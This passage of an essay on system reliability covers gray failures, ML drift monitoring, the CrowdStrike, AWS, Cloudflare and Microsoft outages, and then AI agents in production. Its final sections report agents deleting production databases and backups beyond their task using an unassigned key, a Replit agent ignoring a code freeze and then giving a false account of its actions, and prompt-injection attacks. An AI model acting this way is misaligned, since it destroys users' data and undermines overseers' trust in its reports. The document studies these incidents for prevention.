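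In one type of incident at Azure, a software bug cut customers' virtual machines off from the network. The detector relied on heartbeats that reached it through another program on the same physical computer, without using the broken connection, so it missed the fault. Nobody repaired it until a customer complained. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives a similar example, in which tests inside a data centre succeed while an overloaded firewall stops users from connecting.

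A crash is often easier to survive than a gray failure, because the system detects it and sends the work elsewhere. During a gray failure the faulty machine keeps getting work, and automatic repair can make things worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but because of a bug its reports didn't show this, and the program that distributed data kept sending it more until it crashed. The server restarted with no more space than before, received more data and crashed again. Eventually a detector flagged it as beyond repair and removed it. That left less total space on the remaining servers, so more of them filled up and the failures cascaded.

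Spare equipment can also backfire. Suppose that a request makes *m* calls, each of which passes at random through one of *n* network switches. The chance that the request uses one particular switch at least once is:

1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)ᵐ

If each of a request's 100 calls is routed at random through one of 16 switches, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one call passes through any given switch. The network routes around a switch that stops completely, but not one that silently drops some of its data, so nearly every request is exposed to the fault. Adding more switches makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Huang and colleagues conclude that such a fault delays nearly every request, though whether it does also depends on how much data the switch drops.

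*Gray Failure* says that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but it bases this on experience at one company and gives no count. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of hardware that kept running but far too slowly, including processors at half speed for lack of power. Those reports show that the problem is real and varied, but not how common it is. The problem persists. In a 2024 talk, also titled *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang presented further cases from Azure.

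The obvious remedy is to measure what users experience, but a cloud company can't watch every customer's program from the inside. It can send test requests that resemble customers' requests, as long as these don't overload a system already under strain. It can also combine reports from many machines, since a pattern of failed disk connections may point to one switch that looks healthy by itself. Huang later presented Panorama, a system that makes each component report on the others it interacts with. But many health checks remain crude. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, note that the standard ones in cloud software still return only yes or no.

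### When wrong answers look normal

Machine learning made it harder to tell whether a system was working. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, and another team starts sending the payment amounts in cents instead of dollars. The model still returns a number between 0 and 1 as quickly as before, and no program reports an error, so metrics for speed and failures would look normal.

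In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning models were quick to build but could bring "massive ongoing maintenance costs". The risks they listed included dependence on other teams' data, changes in the outside world, and hidden feedback loops, in which a model influences the data that engineers later use to train or judge it.

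The bank may have to wait weeks to check the model's estimates, because customers can be slow to notice a stolen card number. If the model blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. In the meantime, engineers often check for drift, a change that makes the model's inputs less like its training data.

One common check is the chi-squared test. Suppose the bank takes 1,000 recent payments and compares their sizes with those in a much larger set of training data:

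| Payment | Share in training | Expected in 1,000 | Found | (Found − expected)² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 50% | 500 | 460 | 3.20 |
| $20 to $100 | 30% | 300 | 310 | 0.33 |
| Over $100 | 20% | 200 | 230 | 4.50 |

The last column adds up to 8.03. If nothing had changed, the total would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so 8.03 counts as drift under this test.

The result depends heavily on sample size. With the same shares in 500 payments, the total would be about 4, and the test would not flag a change. With a million payments, the total would reach 28 if the share under $20 rose from 50% to 50.2% and the share over $100 fell from 20% to 19.8%. Hardly anyone would care about a change that small, so a large company also needs to decide how big a change matters.

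Even a large drift may be harmless, for example if people are buying more expensive things before Christmas. It is more worrying when a harmful change causes little drift. If thieves switched to small purchases, and fraud among payments under $20 rose from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the mix of payment sizes would barely change and the test would not detect the problem. Engineers call this concept drift, because the relationship between the inputs and the right answer has changed.

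### The evidence in November 2026

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring models in live use and found only two that monitored concept drift. Changes in inputs and outputs got far more attention, presumably because engineers can measure them without waiting to learn the correct answers.

Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine reported a test in live use. Eight of those nine were among the 24 academic publications, and one was among the other 54 sources, which were mostly product websites and preprints. Companies seldom publish trials on their product pages, so the totals may make the field look less tested than it is. But buyers who rely on those pages have very little evidence of how well the tools work. This is especially true for generative AI, where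 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites, including some for tracing the steps of AI agents.

The review also found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the diagnosis. The most frequently reported difficulty was working out which part of a system had caused a problem. Naveed and colleagues divided these systems into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the results, and no source covered monitoring for all five. Automatic responses were mostly limited to blocking bad outputs or retraining the model. For the bank whose amounts arrive in cents, retraining would help only briefly at best, because the model would fail again as soon as someone corrected the data.

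The researchers recommend checking a sample of cases, including some that the monitor did not flag, against the true outcomes once they are known. To learn about blocked payments, the bank could let through a small random share of those its model would normally stop. Some would be fraudulent, so the bank would have to decide how much money it was willing to lose to find out how often its model is wrong.

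## 2024 to 2026: Routine updates that took down large parts of the internet

By 2024, large technology companies had staged rollouts, traces and alerts tied to error budgets. Ordinary faults at three of them still caused some of the biggest outages on record. The security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud business AWS lost a database service that much of its Virginia region relied on. A month later Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, stopped serving much of its traffic. None of the outages involved an attacker, and all three companies published detailed accounts.

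### CrowdStrike and the 21st field

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. That part loads early when the computer starts so it can catch malware that also loads early.

New versions of CrowdStrike's Falcon program went through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, the company sent out small files of rules that described suspicious behaviour, and it did not release these files in stages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that such a file "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver".

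In February 2024, a new version of Falcon added a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for five months because every rule of this type, like the 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to look up the missing value.

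On July 19, CrowdStrike wrote two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the file containing the rules against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved it. The file went out at 04:09 UTC. When Falcon applied the rule on a customer's machine, it looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

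CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it had reached 8.5 million computers by then. Many of them crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file by hand, often one machine at a time. The number of Windows machines running Falcon did not return to about 99% of its earlier level until July 29.

The validator couldn't have caught this error because it relied on the definition, which described the program incorrectly. Loading the file into a real copy of Falcon on a single test computer would have revealed the crash almost immediately.

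### AWS and the check that went out of date

Programs find DynamoDB, AWS's database service, by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and their numerical addresses. The addresses belong to load balancers, machines that spread requests among servers. AWS automated the directory entries because DynamoDB has many load balancers and the set keeps changing. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components of this automation. The Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers each name should lead to, and the Enactor copies the plan into the directory. AWS ran three independent Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one failed.

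Before starting work, each Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. Late on October 19, 2025, one Enactor was unusually slow:

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer than the current one, which is true | |
| 2 | Meets delays and keeps retrying, while the Planner writes many newer plans | |
| 3 | Still working through its list of names | Applies one of the newest plans to every name |
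| 4 | Reaches DynamoDB's main name and replaces the new plan with its old one | Starts a clean-up of plans much older than its own |
| 5 | | Deletes the old plan, which is now the one in use |

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the directory entry for DynamoDB in Virginia became empty, and programs that looked it up got no address. The missing plan also left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying a new plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

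The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor replaced the plan. The usual fix is to compare and replace the plans in a single step, so that nothing can change in between. The clean-up could also have skipped any plan in use. Customers would then have had an old list of addresses, many of which would probably still have worked. The hypothetical storage-cleaning agent could make the same mistake. If it lists idle volumes at midnight and deletes them at 4 a.m., it may delete one that the finance team used at 2 a.m.

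Engineers had found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m. The disruption continued until 2:20 p.m., so more than 80% of the outage came after they had repaired the original fault.

The first delay was in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. Its management system holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes, using DynamoDB. Many leases had expired, and the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out before they finished. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no procedure for recovering from this. At 4:14 engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 the system had recovered its leases. Another system then had to work through a backlog of network settings, so new virtual machines started without a working network connection.

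Health checks turned this backlog into a new outage. They tested machines before their network settings had arrived, so the same machine could fail one check and pass the next, and automation kept removing machines from service and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the slowdown triggered an automatic switch away from whole zones, which removed healthy capacity. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic switching, and the connection errors stopped.

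Automatic repair also prolonged the trouble at Redshift, another AWS database service. When some of its machines could not renew their credentials, Redshift tried to replace those machines, but EC2 could not supply new ones. Engineers restored the last of the affected databases at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than a day after they had fixed the directory.

### Cloudflare and the file that grew

Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network. The model used about 60 features, and the program that read the file had a limit of 200 because it reserved memory for features in advance.

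At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to control access more precisely. The query that built the feature file listed the columns of a table without specifying which database to use. Until then, it had access to only one. The new permissions also gave it access to the underlying copy of the table, so it listed those columns too. Cloudflare (2025) wrote that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled to pass 200.

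The program checked the limit, but its programmers had not written any response to a file that was too big, so it crashed. Visitors to sites that used Cloudflare got error pages. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify, Uber, Zoom and X among the services that went down.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permissions change |
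| 11:28 | Customers' visitors start to see errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route some services around the failing program |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation of new feature files |
| 14:30 | They install an old file everywhere, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The diagnosis took almost three hours, partly because Cloudflare was changing its database in stages. A query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the database and a good file if it ran elsewhere, so the whole network failed and recovered, sometimes within five minutes. To engineers, this looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely.

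Customers still on an older version of the program got no error pages. That version instead gave every request a bot score of zero, so those who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. This is harder to detect than a crash, for the same reasons that gray failures are.

On December 5, another Cloudflare outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications it served. Engineers had changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites, and the change triggered a different hidden bug.

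### Data that acts like code

The rule file, the address plan and the feature file were all data, but each controlled what a program did, and an error in one could stop the program as completely as an error in its code. Companies still released such data with much less care than code. Cloudflare released new versions of its software first to its own employees, then to free customers and then to everyone else, with automatic rollback if something went wrong. In *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published that December, Cloudflare admitted that configuration changes had no such stages. The system that distributed them could reach 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

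CrowdStrike and Cloudflare released updates quickly because they defend customers against attackers who change their methods daily, and a defence that takes a week to arrive may be useless. Security and safety tools tend to have broad authority for the same reason. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs in the kernel, web traffic passes through Cloudflare's bot filter, and AWS's health checks can remove machines without human approval.

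Microsoft's Azure had a similar failure in October 2025, when a faulty configuration spread through the service that delivers its web traffic. InfoQ (2025) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a software defect let the change bypass the checks meant to block it. On July 23, 2026, Microsoft began repairing one optical device in its network. The tool that calculates how much of the network a repair will affect had a defect, and it extended the repair to every such device on the routes out of a data centre. The disruption lasted five hours, according to *Microsoft’s Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026). *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) notes the irony that this tool presumably makes the network more reliable most of the time.

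These cases fit Perrow's warning that safety devices add new ways to fail. They don't show that the devices do more harm than good, because companies rarely publish a report when a validator blocks a bad file.

The outages lasted longer because the people fixing them needed the systems that had failed. AWS had to repair some of its own tools before it could continue the recovery. Its customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned and could handle getting no response from a service that held account details, but the service returned wrong responses, which caused the site to lock out legitimate users. At Cloudflare, staff reached their tools through the company's own security products. Customers who weren't already logged in to its control panel couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare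 bot test.

### The repairs

CrowdStrike changed Falcon to check that the list is long enough before reading from it. A check at the point of use works whatever caused the error, whether a wrong definition, a bad query or a damaged download. After its outage, Cloudflare decided to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from outside. A program also needs a safe way to continue after it detects bad data, as Cloudflare's crash at the 200-feature limit shows.

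One way is to keep using the last version that worked. Falling back to a feature file that was five minutes old would have had almost no effect on Cloudflare's customers. Microsoft recovered from its October 2025 outage by returning to a "last known good" configuration, which it installed in phases, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. But the fallback can hide a fault, as Bainbridge warned that automatic controllers can. A bot filter could run on a month-old file and let new bots through, so someone should get an alert when the file is too old.

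Companies also began releasing configuration in stages. This would almost certainly have contained the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures, because a bad file crashed the program soon after it arrived. It would have done little to limit the AWS outage, where the fault depended on the timing of two programs and not on a new version.

After its health-check problem, AWS limited how much capacity a load balancer can remove when checks fail. Suppose a service has 100 servers and enough work to fully occupy 60. A faulty health check reports that 70 have failed. If the automation removes all 70, the other 30 get twice the work they can handle and may fail. If it can remove only 20 before a person decides whether to remove more, the remaining 80 are more than enough for the work.

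Such a limit does less harm than one might expect, even when the 70 servers really have failed. The 80 still in service would include 30 that work. Those 30 would receive 37.5% of the requests, about 22 servers' worth of work, and could handle them all. Removing all 70 failed servers would let at most 50% of requests succeed, and possibly none if the overload crashed the remaining 30. The right limit depends on how much spare capacity the service has.

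Emergency access is the most awkward problem to fix, because an intruder could also use a route around the normal login. Cloudflare had given emergency access to only a handful of people, and it worked for only a few tools. That was sensible for security but slowed the recovery. Wider access needs its own logging and alerts, and people have to practise using it.

### Code Orange and the outages that followed

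Cloudflare stopped other work to make these repairs, in a project it called Code Orange. On May 1, it announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that they were complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses bad changes. Cloudflare says this now applies "in most cases", so some changes can presumably still reach the whole network at once.

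If a new feature file is unreadable, Cloudflare's machines now keep the old one. If there is no old one, they let traffic through without a bot score. Cloudflare also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers, and it releases new versions to free customers first. It built backup access to 18 important internal services, and on April 7 more than 200 staff practised using it. AI models review all code against written rules, one of which forbids the programming shortcut behind the November crash. Cloudflare says these rules would have caught the faults behind both outages before release. That's probably true, but it is much harder to write rules for faults that haven't happened yet.

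The Code Orange work caused an outage before it was finished. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and that Cloudflare staff removed unwanted blocks by hand. Code Orange aimed to replace such risky manual work with automation. The new clean-up task was supposed to request the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the setting that selects them blank, so the server returned every customer's blocks and the task began deleting them all.

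The task removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Full recovery took until 23:03 UTC, just over five hours after the deletions began. Engineers had tested what happened when a customer removed a block, but not what the task would do when it ran on its own.

The damage was limited because the task deleted the blocks gradually, at 22 a minute. Deleting them all would have taken a little over three hours. A rule that no task may remove more than 100 blocks without approval would have stopped it in under five minutes. Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker of this kind, to halt changes that are too fast or too broad. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) describes the outage as another case of a system meant to improve reliability contributing to an incident.

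Cloudflare has had no comparable global outage since Code Orange ended. Users reported trouble reaching sites on September 3, 2026, but Cloudflare said its services were operating normally (IBTimes Australia, *Cloudflare Down?*, 2026). The same article cites a tracker that had counted 76 outages of Cloudflare components in 30 days, most of them presumably small. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists only one Cloudflare incident, the one in February.

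Seven months without a similar outage is weak evidence that Code Orange worked. Cloudflare called the November outage its worst since 2019. If such outages happen once every six years on average, the chance of seven months without one would be about 91% even if Code Orange had achieved nothing. The change in how feature files are released is better evidence, because a bad file would now reach a small share of traffic first. Cloudflare could demonstrate this by releasing one on purpose.

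### A fault that passed every stage

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft 365 failed for almost 24 hours, and many people lost access to their email. A change to its gateway servers, which handle incoming connections, caused the outage. Microsoft had released the change in stages over several weeks in July, and it had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The change contained a bug that made tasks queue for a shared resource, and the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that load tests had used only older, weaker machines.

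Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that together exposed the bug. Maintenance had reduced capacity by about 14%. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved automatically to the gateways that served email. North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the system could normally have handled all three at once.

As servers stopped responding, automation sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. At worst, more than 80% of the gateway servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. A separate fault had disabled the barriers between regions that should have contained the failure.

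Engineers couldn't quickly roll back the bad change because it was months old. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that they had to build a new update to undo it, while waiting traffic overwhelmed each server they brought back. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* reports that Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and a different response when Teams has trouble. A load test on the newest hardware, with Teams traffic added and some servers missing, might have prevented this outage, but gradual release wouldn't have.

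### Why ordinary faults do so much damage

CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. An attacker would have had to get malicious code into each one's kernel to do the same. CrowdStrike already had permission to change what its software did there, and customers' machines accepted its file because it was genuine. Most security is designed to stop outsiders, so it offers little protection against a trusted supplier's mistakes.

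The mistake then spreads as fast as the distribution system can deliver it. Knight Capital's router ruined the firm in 45 minutes, and Cloudflare's configuration system could reach most of its network before anyone had time to read an alert. The result is a common-cause failure, because servers that run the same program and read the same bad file can all fail at once, including a backup that runs another copy of the program.

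Large failures also tend to come from hidden faults. If a fault causes trouble on the first server, engineers usually fix it there. Faults that get through testing and staged rollout cause trouble only under a rare condition, such as a value in the 21st field or a heavy load on a new processor. By the time that condition occurs, the fault is on every server, and engineers may have forgotten the change that caused it.

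Surveys provide some support for this. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites a report from the monitoring company Splunk in which network and IT problems caused 43% of downtime events, application or infrastructure failures 24%, and cybersecurity problems about 30%. Splunk sells tools for all of these, and the share of events doesn't measure their size. Haranas found that the year's major cloud outages came mainly from software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. But a list of outages leaves out thefts of secrets and money, which make up much of the damage attackers do.

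### Recoverable harm and deliberate harm

The best argument against treating ordinary faults as seriously as attacks is that people usually recover from them. Microsoft found no business email that had been permanently lost. CrowdStrike's customers got nearly all their machines working again within ten days. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant, Roman Siewko, who put AWS's availability over five years at 99.95%, even including the October outage. That is about 22 hours of downtime, most of it from that outage.

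Unlike a fault, an attacker can adapt. An attacker can find and destroy the backups first, choose the worst possible day, or copy secrets, an exposure that can't be reversed. Attacks can also cause physical damage that a rollback can't repair, as when drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 and damaged the buildings.

This objection is largely right about the worst cases. Nothing in the outages of 2024 to 2026 suggests that a faulty update would do as much harm as a capable enemy intent on doing the most damage. But recovery depends on what the system controls. The Therac-25 gave patients radiation overdoses, which could not be undone the way a cloud company restores a web page. Some harm from outages is also easy to miss. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that some British police forces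 had trouble with email and online crime reporting during the Microsoft outage, but nobody knows how many people gave up on reporting a crime.

Ordinary faults can also help attackers. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had improvised workarounds, including who had approved emergency routing changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone had set up a new connection "just for now" that was still open. An intruder could use any of these workarounds long after the outage ended. Cloudflare's new fallback has a similar weakness, because an attacker who can make the bot filter fail may get past it.

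Attackers can also use trusted update channels. In 2017 they hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware spread through companies' networks and erased computers around the world, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. A staged rollout would catch a malicious update that crashed the first machines, but an attacker who knew about the stages could program the malware to stay inactive until the rollout was finished. An ordinary fault can also lead to a break-in, as when misconfigured test environments let AI agents break into real companies' systems in 2026.

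## 2025 to 2026: AI agents with access to production, and new risk inventories

The programs behind the outages at CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare carried out steps that engineers had written in advance. An AI agent is given a goal and a set of tools and works out the steps itself. During 2025 and 2026, companies gave agents access to production (the live system), and some of those agents deleted data that people needed.

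### What changes when the automation is an agent

A reviewer can list everything an ordinary clean-up script might do, because the script opens the files its author named and sends the commands its author wrote. Nobody can write such a list for an agent, because when one approach fails, it may try another that its users never considered. For example, a key (a string of characters that gives a program access to a service) in a forgotten file is fairly harmless as long as no program opens that file, but an agent trying to get around an obstacle may open it and use the key.

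An agent also reads text that its owner didn't write, such as web pages and emails, and a language model has no reliable way to separate information from instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text the agent will read. Text written in good faith can also mislead an agent. If someone labelled a storage volume "old test data" in 2023 and the finance team later reused it, the hypothetical storage-cleaning agent might rely on the outdated label.

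*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) explains that many agents keep only the latest part of a long session in view and may drop important instructions from the beginning. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user had told an assistant built on OpenClaw, an agent program, to only suggest which emails to delete. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the session, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

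Much of the older practice still works for AI agents. STPA's questions about a delete command, for example, apply to an agent as they do to a script. Least privilege and separate backups work even when no one knows why the agent acted.

Testing is affected more, because an agent may act differently on the same input. If the storage agent makes the right decision about the finance volume on 98% of nights, and each night is independent, it has an 87% chance of completing a week-long trial without a mistake but an 84% chance of making at least one within 90 nights.

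### The same task, five times

Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation by running each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, then:

consistency on one task = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

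Consistency was low for all 15 models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. The researchers had switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the provider allowed this, but some variation remains, partly because a busy server may group its calculations differently. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which would be important if an agent had to copy a volume before deleting it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

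To measure robustness, the researchers changed the conditions and compared the results:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

Most models performed well when tools failed at random or returned data in a new format, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. One would expect the opposite from a person, who would hardly notice the difference between "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

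These tests covered 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, with one agent program for each set. None of the tasks involved running servers, so a company can't use the scores to estimate how often an agent would damage a live system.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, it lost its production database. Its founder, Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent in the title was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

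The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not match those the system expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

To do this the agent needed a key, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the key gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single delete command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. It removed the production database and the backups that PocketOS could see, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

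The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

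### The agent's errors and the infrastructure's

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken its rule against destructive commands. Crane called this a confession, but the model wrote the explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what produced the action. The agent's actions are clearer evidence. It deleted a volume without finding out what was on it, and used a key that nobody had given it for the task.

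Railway's system would have carried out the same command from a script containing a typo. According to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command through the API, the interface for other software, the system deleted the volume immediately.

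Crane wrote that every Railway key had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered keys limited to one workspace, project or environment, but accepted that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower key might not have prevented the deletion, because these options limit where a key works and PocketOS needed to limit what it could do. A key for managing the live site's web addresses has to work in production, and it might still have been able to delete the volume there.

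PocketOS was partly responsible too, because it left a powerful key where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway's control. But Crane is right that customers could reasonably expect something called a backup to survive the loss of the original.

### What PocketOS got back

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery and said it took 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had separate off-site disaster backups, and Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS was running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

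So a good copy existed throughout the weekend, and most of the disruption came from the time it took to find this out. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. A recovery plan needs to include telling customers which copies exist and whom to call, as well as keeping the copies.

Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a key that allowed any action, and an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) confirms that people can now undo a deletion through the API for 48 hours. Abdelwahab wrote that the problem "can't happen moving forward", which is true only if someone notices the deletion within those 48 hours. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

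Public records of the accident differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions the recovery and classifies the deletion as unintentional. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written summary, still lists "significant data loss". Anyone who uses such entries to count accidents needs to check the outcome of each one.

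### Replit, nine months earlier

SaaStr, a community for software businesses, lost its production database the same way before PocketOS did. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then gave a false account of what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

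Wang, Alam and colleagues tested the reported cause, that development work used the same database as the live site. They built an offline copy of the setup in which an agent had to fix a bug, and running the usual software tests erased 1,206 live records. In a second version, the tests used a temporary database and everything else stayed the same. Agents built on five current models erased the live records in about half of their sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. The experiment shows that a capable agent can destroy a database while doing something sensible, such as testing its own work. The researchers had no access to Replit's logs, so the experiment doesn't prove what the original agent did.

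### Counting the accidents

The PocketOS and Replit accidents became famous, so they can't show how common such accidents are. Wang, Alam and colleagues used AI agents to search the web for incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and to check each report against the most detailed source available. They found 253 incidents and corrected 76 of the records. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

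After exclusions, 199 incidents remained. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those used prompt injection. Another 72 had caused real harm, most often data loss. Only two of those 72 involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker.

AI models assigned these labels, so some may be wrong. Another model relabelled all 72 cases, and in 66 of them its label matched the original on whether there was an attacker. Even if the original labels missed an attacker in all six of the other cases, 56 of the 72 would still have had no attacker.

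Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, give a lower share. Their employer sells security products for agents. They gathered public reports from 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates, and had a second person review all 487 records:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
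| Weakness disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Failures with no attacker make up 19% of these records but 47% of those with real harm. The registry also covers accidents with driverless machines. Of the 81 harmful events in which a generative AI system took the action itself, 34 (42%) had no attacker.

Part of the gap between 42% and 86% comes from definitions, since Wang, Alam and colleagues put ten attack campaigns in a separate group. Including those would lower their figure to about 76%. The rest probably reflects differences in where and how the two teams searched. Both counts may miss more attacks than accidents, because a company knows when its database is gone but may never notice a careful thief. Kumar and colleagues warn that such numbers are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

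Two narrower collections describe the damage. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) graded about 550 problems with coding agents that people had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 31% involved lost data. In one of the 550, an agent set up a far larger database than a small project needed, which wasted $2,400 over six months. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. Of the reports that indicated whether the data could be recovered, 40% described a permanent loss of some or all of it. Of those that described what the agent did next, 68% showed it carrying on as if nothing had happened. People rarely file a report when everything works, so these percentages are shares of reported problems, not of all uses of agents.

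### Are accidents or attacks more dangerous?

The replications allow a fairer comparison than the counts because the researchers controlled the conditions. They built 108 replications from 96 incidents. Each replication included the reported hazard, and nearly all had a matching version without it. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

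| Replications | Harm with the hazard, across the five models |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 20% to 31% |
| Prompt injection and other untrusted instructions | 0% to 28% |
| Malicious or altered tools and packages | 49% to 73% |

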